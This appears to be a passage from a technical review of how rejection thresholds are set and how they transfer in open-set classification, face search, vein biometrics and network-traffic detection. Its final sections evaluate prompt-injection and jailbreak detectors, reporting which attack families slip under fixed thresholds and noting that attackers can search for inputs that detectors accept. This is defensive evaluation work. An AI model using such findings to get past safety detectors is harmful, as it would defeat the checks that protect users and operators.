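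Another reason for the low results on Hard is that unknowns made up half of the images used to set the threshold but 83% of the test images (49,000 of 59,000). That difference alone calls for a stricter threshold. Rejecting every image would have scored 0.83, far above both methods.

The loss caused by the threshold is the gap between a method's accuracy and the accuracy it would have had with the best threshold in hindsight. Cruz and colleagues plot this gap in their supplement for OpenImage-O and SUN but not for this test. However, the numbers of images give its minimum size. A threshold high enough to reject every image would score 0.83, so the best threshold must score at least that. The loss was therefore at least 0.20 for PostMax and 0.16 for softmax. These figures combine the effects of harder unknowns, a larger share of unknowns and different known images, which the experiment can't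 separate.

### Changing the weight on known inputs

Cruz and colleagues also varied α, the weight on known inputs, when setting the threshold. A developer more worried about accepting unknowns would use a lower α. The table shows average accuracy over the seven test sets from the main experiment, again for Hiera-H with Hard stand-ins.

| Weight on known inputs, α | PostMax | Softmax | Largest logit |
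|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The repeated value of 0.53 almost certainly comes from rejecting every image. Unknowns make up 53% of the images in these tests on average, and the spread of results across the tests matches the spread in the share of unknowns. With an α of 0.20, the softmax threshold was apparently so high that the classifier never assigned an image to a known class.

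Choosing a threshold by OSA can lead to rejecting every input when the stand-ins are hard to reject. With a weight of α = 0.20 on known inputs, rejecting everything in the validation set gives an OSA of 0.80. Suppose a lower threshold would accept and correctly label 30% of known images but also accept 8% of the stand-ins. OSA would gain 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.060 and lose 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064, so rejecting everything would still score higher. The real unknowns may be much easier to reject, and the same lower threshold might have accepted only 1% of them. A developer who combines hard stand-ins with a low weight on known inputs should therefore also limit the false rejection rate.

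### The objection to stand-ins from another dataset

Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) chose not to use OOSA in *SmoothOperator*. They study classifiers that distinguish similar species of bird, models of car or types of aircraft, where the unknowns are other birds, cars or aircraft. They object that the stand-in unknowns used to set OOSA's threshold often come from another dataset. The threshold then has no connection to the boundary between known and unknown classes in the domain being tested, so a poor result may be due to the stand-ins rather than the classifier.

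This is a good reason not to use OOSA alone to compare classifiers. If a bird classifier's threshold is based on pictures of cars, its accuracy on unknown birds depends heavily on how cars happen to score. But a developer without pictures of unknown birds faces this problem, and a measure that avoids it can't show how well the system would work. Comparing classifiers therefore requires AUROC or the classification rate curve, while evaluating the threshold requires OOSA together with the best accuracy in hindsight.

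Bahavan and colleagues set the threshold without stand-ins for the unknown classes, but they do use stand-ins to tune training. They choose how strongly training adjusts to each image using images from different fine-grained datasets as validation unknowns.

Their results also suggest that a score chosen on easy unknowns may be the wrong one for hard unknowns, which are more similar to the known classes. The table gives AUROC for SpHOR, one of their baseline training methods.

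| Known classes | Easy, softmax | Easy, PostMax | Hard, softmax | Hard, PostMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.808 | 0.825 | 0.722 | 0.710 |
| Aircraft | 0.844 | 0.863 | 0.780 | 0.757 |
| Cars | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.814 | 0.811 |

A developer who compared the two scores on easy birds or aircraft would choose PostMax, but softmax was better on the hard ones. The differences were small, at most 0.024, and the two scores were practically equal on cars. Still, a developer who chose the wrong score can't correct that by moving the threshold.

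### One threshold across different unknown species

Unknowns can also differ enough to matter within a single application. Kareinen et al. classified images of Baltic Sea phytoplankton (microscopic organisms that live by photosynthesis). They divided 50 classes into five groups of ten and ran the experiment five times, each time with a different group as the unknowns, training on the other 40 classes.

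The experiment compared a single threshold with the class-specific quantiles described earlier. Each method used one value in all five tests, chosen because it gave the best average result on validation data over the five runs. The validation data included unknown classes, so the experiment is easier than a real deployment.

The table shows the mean and standard deviation over the five runs. ArcFace and CAC are training methods that place images of the same class close together, and ResNet and DenseNet are types of network.

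| Method | Known images accepted with the right label, single threshold | False acceptance rate, single threshold | Known images accepted with the right label, class thresholds | False acceptance rate, class thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax, ResNet | 93.1% ± 1.0 | 28.4% ± 7.2 | 93.3% ± 0.2 | 32.9% ± 4.9 |
| OpenMax, DenseNet | 93.6% ± 1.3 | 30.4% ± 12.8 | 95.0% ± 0.5 | 40.6% ± 12.2 |
| ArcFace, ResNet | 93.2% ± 1.8 | 26.3% ± 10.2 | 92.2% ± 0.8 | 19.9% ± 7.4 |
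| CAC, ResNet | 95.0% ± 1.0 | 27.1% ± 8.1 | 93.3% ± 0.3 | 29.8% ± 7.7 |
| CAC, DenseNet | 94.4% ± 2.2 | 31.4% ± 10.4 | 93.2% ± 0.2 | 26.5% ± 7.1 |

With a single threshold, the false acceptance rate had a standard deviation of 7 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 to 2 points for accuracy on known images. Setting a threshold for each class made results on known images even steadier, as expected from a rule based on known scores, but the false acceptance rate still varied by 5 to 12 points.

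This variation could also come from the known classes and the network, because each run used different known classes and a newly trained network as well as different unknowns. But those changes would have affected the results on known classes too, and those results hardly varied.

The variation was larger for zooplankton, which are small drifting animals. Each run left out only three classes, plus five very rare ones that appeared only in the test. With a single threshold, the standard deviation of the false acceptance rate was 17 to 19 percentage points, and using a separate threshold for each class did not reduce it. With so few unknown classes, one that closely resembles a known class can change the result considerably.

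Little of this showed in overall accuracy, probably because unknowns made up too small a part of the test. For CAC with ResNet and a single threshold, the false acceptance rate on zooplankton was 24.1% with a standard deviation of 18.3 points, while accuracy over all images was 93.7% with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

Kareinen et al. conclude that a single threshold is good enough when developers have examples of unknown classes to set it with. Their average results support this, but the false acceptance rate for a new group of species could easily differ from the average by ten percentage points or more.

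### Large pretrained models

Networks trained on very large and varied collections can separate unknowns from known classes better. In the CIFAR-10 test by Bhatti and colleagues, the logit-based score had an AUROC of 0.875 with features from CLIP and 0.646 with features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The thresholds that rejected 95% of the unknowns also rejected 37.6% of the known examples with CLIP and 84.7% with the ResNet-50. A misplaced threshold can do less harm when the scores of knowns and unknowns overlap less, but the researchers set these thresholds on the test unknowns, so the results don't show how well either would work on other unknowns.

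*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compares zero-shot detectors, which use a large pretrained model without training it further on the known classes, in 17 domains. The best detector in one domain was often not the best in another. The Mahalanobis distance performed best on average but failed badly on ImageNet. NegLabel, which also compares each image with words for things outside the known classes, had the best worst-case result, but it too failed badly on CIFAR-100 and on handwritten digits. The best score differed even between closely related collections of fine-grained classes, so a developer who knows only that the inputs will be photographs can't predict which score will work best.

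The paper also shows that labels such as "far" are a poor guide to how a threshold will transfer. One common ImageNet benchmark treats four image collections as far unknowns, but some of their images look much like ImageNet photographs, and one is a re-encoded copy of an image from ImageNet's validation set. Accepting that copy is correct, but the benchmark counts it as a false acceptance. Before using such a collection as stand-ins for unknown classes, developers should check the highest-scoring images, which most influence a strict threshold and are the most likely to belong to a known class.

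## How do thresholds hold up in face search and attack detection?

In face search, the known classes are the people enrolled in the photo database, and everyone else is unknown. A false acceptance can lead to a wrongful arrest, and a false rejection can lose investigators a lead. In attack detection, harmless inputs are the known class and new kinds of attack are the unknown classes. A false rejection blocks a legitimate user, and a false acceptance lets an attack through. Developers of face search have a large advantage because they can easily photograph people who are not enrolled, whereas nobody can collect examples of attacks that don't exist yet.

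### Setting a threshold for face search

A face search program compares a photograph with every enrolled photograph and gives each comparison a similarity score. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk on tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two ways to use these scores. In an investigation, there is no threshold, and a person reviews the best candidates, for example the top eight. In "lights out" identification, the program itself decides and returns only candidates that reach a threshold. If the two best candidates score 3.142 and 2.998, a threshold of 3.0 leaves only the first.

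Operators usually start from a target false acceptance rate, which NIST calls the false positive identification rate. This is the share of searches for people who are not enrolled that return at least one candidate. To reach a target of 0.3%, an operator could search for 9,999 such people, record the highest score from each search, and set the threshold at the 30th highest recorded score. The next person who is not enrolled has a 30 in 10,000 chance of scoring above it. This is the conformal rule described earlier, applied to unknowns instead of known inputs, and it requires later searches to be exchangeable with the recorded ones.

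The false rejection rate then depends on how well the software works. According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), one of the best programs missed only 0.15% of enrolled people at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%. Conditions also matter a great deal. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that in NIST tests at a target of 0.3%, 45 of 105 programs were more than 99% accurate with 1.6 million enrolled photographs. Only three were that accurate when the database held 3 million and the two photographs of a person were at least 12 years apart.

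### Why one threshold does not fit every search

A threshold applies only to the program it was set for. Grother used four face recognition programs to compare two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. The last column shows how often photographs of two different people would score at least as high as the Lennon pair.

| Program | Score | False match rate at that score |
|---|---|---|
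| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | under 0.00005% |
| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | under 0.00005% |
| Cogent Thales, 2014 | 2521 | 48% |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 0.2% |

The NEC score is higher than the Paravision score but is much weaker evidence of a match. An operator who updates the software therefore has to set the threshold again.

The same threshold gives different error rates for different groups of people, even within one program. Grother shows results for a program that compares two photographs at a time, with a threshold meant to give one false match in about 33,000 comparisons. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35 born in the same country, the actual rate was 1 in 24,000 for Poland, 1 in 2,600 for Mexico, 1 in 1,600 for Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 for Ghana. If a search made 1,000 such comparisons and their errors were independent, it would return at least one false match about 4% of the time for men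 born in Poland and about 48% for men born in Ghana.

Small differences in score can produce gaps this large. In one NIST test of a search program on police photographs, the threshold for white men was 3.238 at a target false acceptance rate of 0.3% and 3.132 at a target of 3%. If another group's scores against strangers were all about 0.1 higher, its false acceptance rate at the 3.238 threshold would be about ten times the 0.3% target.

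The threshold also depends on image quality and the contents of the database. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, using police photographs of 12,926 Black men. They searched nine versions of the database with the original photographs and three degraded sets, one blurred, one reduced to 18 by 18 pixels and one reduced to 14 by 14. For each of the 36 combinations, they found the threshold that made the two error rates equal.

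On original photographs, this threshold rose from 0.455 with one enrolled photograph per person to 0.519 with four, because extra photographs give a stranger more chances to score high. At 14 by 14 pixels, it rose from 0.296 with 2,500 people enrolled to 0.322 with 12,500. Image quality affected the threshold more than the number of photographs or people did. The average across the nine databases was 0.488 for original photographs and 0.316 for the smallest ones.

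### Agreement instead of a threshold

Pangelinan and colleagues propose replacing the threshold with a vote. Ten face-matching networks each return their best match, and the system accepts it only if all ten return the same person. If the person is enrolled, the right photograph should rank first in every network. If not, the networks are likely to return different lookalikes. On original photographs with one enrolled image per person, the ten networks returned an average of 1.0 different people when the right person was enrolled and 4.3 when the right person was not.

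The table compares this rule with two thresholds, using a database with two photographs per person. The fixed threshold, 0.495, was set on original photographs. The adjusted threshold is set separately for each image quality so that the two error rates are equal. An operator could not set it this way without knowing who was enrolled.

| Search photographs | Error | Fixed threshold | Adjusted threshold | Agreement of ten |
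|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | False rejection | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Original | False acceptance | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.1% |
| 18 by 18 pixels | False rejection | 67.0% | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| 18 by 18 pixels | False acceptance | 0% | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| 14 by 14 pixels | False rejection | 99.1% | 35.6% | 67.0% |
| 14 by 14 pixels | False acceptance | 0% | 34.9% | 1.6% |

The fixed threshold rejected almost everyone on the smallest images. Agreement among the ten networks still identified a third of the enrolled people and rarely accepted anyone who was not enrolled. On good photographs, however, all ten networks agreed on the wrong person in 6.1% of searches for people who were not enrolled, about 20 times the 0.3% target in the NIST tests.

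Poor images can cause false matches, not just the safer missed matches they caused here with the fixed threshold. Grother shows an image of 32 by 24 pixels that scores high against a photograph of someone else, and reports that both false and missed matches increase as a face turns away from the camera.

Pangelinan and colleagues conclude that agreement is as accurate on degraded images as the best possible threshold, but this is true only of thresholds that equalise the two errors. For four of the databases, the paper also gives results for the threshold with the highest accuracy, which was 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate than agreement on the smallest images.

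Another claimed advantage of agreement is that it identifies people more reliably. Of the enrolled people accepted on the smallest images, the ten networks correctly identified at least 97%, compared with 66–84% for the adjusted threshold. But agreement also accepted far fewer people than the adjusted threshold did, and a stricter threshold would probably have identified a larger share correctly too. The fixed threshold, for example, accepted at most 1.7% of enrolled people on these images and correctly identified all of those.

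The vote also has settings that act much like a threshold. With one photograph per person and original images, requiring ten networks to agree instead of two cut the false acceptance rate from 35.2% to 5.7%. On the smallest images, the same change raised the false rejection rate from 48.1% to 72.3%. An operator could also allow some disagreement, but no single limit on the number of different names worked best at every image quality.

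It is unclear how well the method would work in a real police search. The ten networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. The degraded images were artificial, and the largest database held about 13,000 people, compared with about 12 million in NIST's tests. A larger database is more likely to contain a lookalike that all ten networks wrongly match.

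### People as stand-ins for other people

Holding out known classes suits biometric systems better than most object classifiers. A face search system mostly receives faces, and people who are not enrolled often come from the same population as those who are, whereas a classifier trained on animals may receive a picture of a teapot. A face network also learns to compare people in general, so operators can enrol someone without retraining it. Adding a class to an object classifier involves retraining, which shifts its scores.

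Pilarek, Musialek and Górska (2026), in *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning*, apply this method to vein images. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers and compares it with the average for each enrolled finger, wrist or hand. They choose the threshold using a validation set that contains both enrolled identities and others they deliberately leave unenrolled. Another group, typically 30% of the people, appears only in the final test.

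The table shows how often the best match was correct for enrolled people. It also shows the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false rejections and false acceptances are equally frequent.

| Images | People | Best match correct | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers (MMCBNU_6000) | 100 | 99.6% | 1.6% |
| Wrists (FYO) | 160 | 98.5% | 4.9% |
| Backs of hands | 251 | 99.6% | 13.4% |
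| Fingers (UTFVP) | 60 | 91.5% | 31.5% |

The system recognised enrolled hands as reliably as the first set of fingers but was much worse at rejecting strangers. Pilarek and colleagues attribute the poor result on UTFVP to the dataset's small size (1,440 images). Size alone can't explain it, since the wrist collection has only 1,920 images and gave much better results.

These figures don't show how well the held-out identities worked as stand-ins, because finding the equal error rate requires the scores of the test strangers. The paper also lists AUROC as a possible measure to maximise when choosing the threshold, but AUROC is the same at every threshold. A limit on the false acceptance rate, another criterion the paper mentions, would work.

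Held-out people are also poor stand-ins for close relatives. Grother reports that multiple births made up about 3.2% of live births in the United States in 2022, and that identical twins can score as high as two photographs of the same person. If few of the held-out people have a twin or sibling in the database, the measured rate barely reflects these cases. Labelling mistakes have the opposite effect. If one person appears in the records under two names, a correct match looks like a false acceptance with a very high score. At a strict target, a few such mistakes can raise the threshold.

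### Attack detectors on unfamiliar data

A prompt injection is text intended to override the instructions a developer or user has given to a language model. Developers often screen the model's input with a detector that estimates the probability that a text is an attack. The detector blocks texts that score above a threshold, whereas the methods discussed so far reject inputs that score below one.

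Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several detectors on 694 prompts. They set each detector's threshold to maximize macro-F1 on 149 validation prompts, then used the same threshold on three unfamiliar collections. A detector based on the language model RoBERTa had an accuracy of 96.4% and an AUROC of 0.98 on new prompts from the original sources. On the largest unfamiliar collection, where half the prompts were attacks, its accuracy fell to 67.7% and its AUROC to 0.84.

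The paper doesn't report the two error rates at the fixed threshold, but its accuracy and macro-F1 imply that the detector blocked roughly 63% of harmless prompts and missed only 1–2% of attacks. (Swapping the two error rates would give the same accuracy and macro-F1, but it would contradict the paper's results at low false rejection rates.) The AUROC of 0.84 doesn't show this imbalance. A simpler detector had a lower AUROC (0.80) but higher accuracy (72.2%) at its own fixed threshold. The small validation set may be part of the problem. It contained only 41 harmless prompts, so each one wrongly blocked raised the measured false rejection rate by 2.4 percentage points.

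Shire and Kim (2026) found similar false alarms in *PIDS-Bench*, where they also chose thresholds on validation data, using F1. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on familiar data but blocked about a third of the harmless, security-related prompts taken from public collections. These prompts were deliberately hard, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the detector would block ordinary users.

Other changes of subject increased either false alarms or missed attacks, but not both. A simple word-based detector blocked 25.2% of harmless legal texts but caught as many attacks as before. A detector based on a small language model missed 56.5% of attacks in text about code, although it caught nearly all attacks in other text.

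When Shire and Kim trained the same type of detector five times with different random seeds, the chosen threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. This is probably because the detector separated the validation data almost perfectly, so many thresholds gave nearly the same F1. The choice between them matters once unfamiliar inputs get intermediate scores. But no threshold solved the problem with security-related prompts. Even the thresholds with the fewest false rejections, among those that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, wrongly rejected an average of 22.6% to 27.7% of these prompts, depending on the type of detector.

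A threshold can also fail by missing attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the thresholds of three publicly available detectors so that each blocked 1% of 399 harmless prompts. With those thresholds unchanged, the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97% across different collections.

Some evaluations avoid this problem by setting the threshold on the test data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets its threshold to give a 1% false rejection rate on the same harmless inputs it uses for testing, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

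### When the unknown attacks are in the validation data

A more serious shortcut is to put examples of the "unknown" classes in the validation set. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Known Meets Unknown*, a study of traffic in industrial control networks, which run equipment such as gas pipelines. In each of three datasets, they left half of the classes out of training to serve as unknowns. Following an earlier study, they put a fifth of the examples from those classes in the validation set and the rest in the test set.

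Developers used validation data to choose the rejection threshold and three other settings separately for each dataset, which gave thresholds of 13.0, 4.5 and 9.9. The test therefore measures how well the system rejects new examples of attack types already used for tuning, which is easier than rejecting a new type of attack. To test the harder task, researchers would have to use different unknown classes for validation and testing. With five unknown classes, for example, they could use two for validation and the other three only for testing.

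The method also learns from the unlabelled test inputs. It adds random noise to the network's internal weights and measures how much the output changes. Inputs whose output changes little count as unknown, and the method uses them as examples to train two further classifiers, which sort the remaining test inputs. Compared with the threshold alone, these classifiers raised accuracy from 72.0% to 99.96% on the first dataset and from 73.0% to 95.3% on the second, and left it at 99.7% on the third. Most of the gain on the first two datasets required a large batch of traffic that already contained the new classes. A developer could collect such a batch only after deployment, as in the methods that use unlabelled data.

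### Setting the threshold on harmless inputs alone

Zhao and colleagues mention a rule, from earlier work on network traffic, that rejects any input scoring lower than every known example. The rule needs no examples of unknown classes, but it has the same weaknesses as the lowest-density rule described earlier.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested quantile thresholds instead. They used them with detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model produce output it was trained to refuse. Most of the detectors examine the model's internal signals. Their scores may depend on examples of harmful requests, but the researchers set the threshold using only harmless prompts. The attacks came from twelve families.

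The table shows the results for one detector, MTK, on four language models. The first threshold was meant to block 5% of harmless prompts and came from 200 prompts in a curated collection. The second came from about 1,000 prompts written by real users. Both false rejection rates were measured on a separate sample of real users' prompts.

| Language model | False rejection rate, curated threshold | False rejection rate, real-user threshold | Mean false acceptance rate, real-user threshold |
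|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 25.8% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 39.2% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 44.6% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly have raised the false rejection rate from 5% to about 9%, but not to these levels. The detector scored the curated prompts as less suspicious than real ones, so the two were not exchangeable. Calibrating on real prompts largely corrected the false rejection rate, but the detector then missed more attacks. On Llama-2, the mean false acceptance rate rose from 3.5% to 43.0%.

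Performance varies widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. For one family on Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but missed 99.8% of the attacks at the real-user threshold. To see how this can happen, suppose 8% of harmless prompts look more suspicious than every attack in a family, and the other 92% look less suspicious. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that blocks only the most suspicious 5% of harmless prompts catches none of the attacks.

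On Llama-2, scores for attacks from the same family clustered just short of the threshold. MTK caught 11.4% of these attacks when it blocked 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them when it blocked 7.6%. A developer without examples of this family could not know that such a small change would matter so much.

The attacks in this test were already public, and nobody had adapted them to the detectors. Real attackers can look for inputs that a detector accepts, so the worst-case theorems about unknown classes are more relevant here than in most uses of image classifiers.

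Adding examples of a missed attack can improve detection of that attack but worsen detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful examples that MTK uses for comparison with prompts resembling the missed family, then reset the threshold using harmless prompts. On Llama-3, the detection rate for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the detection rate for the targeted family from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.
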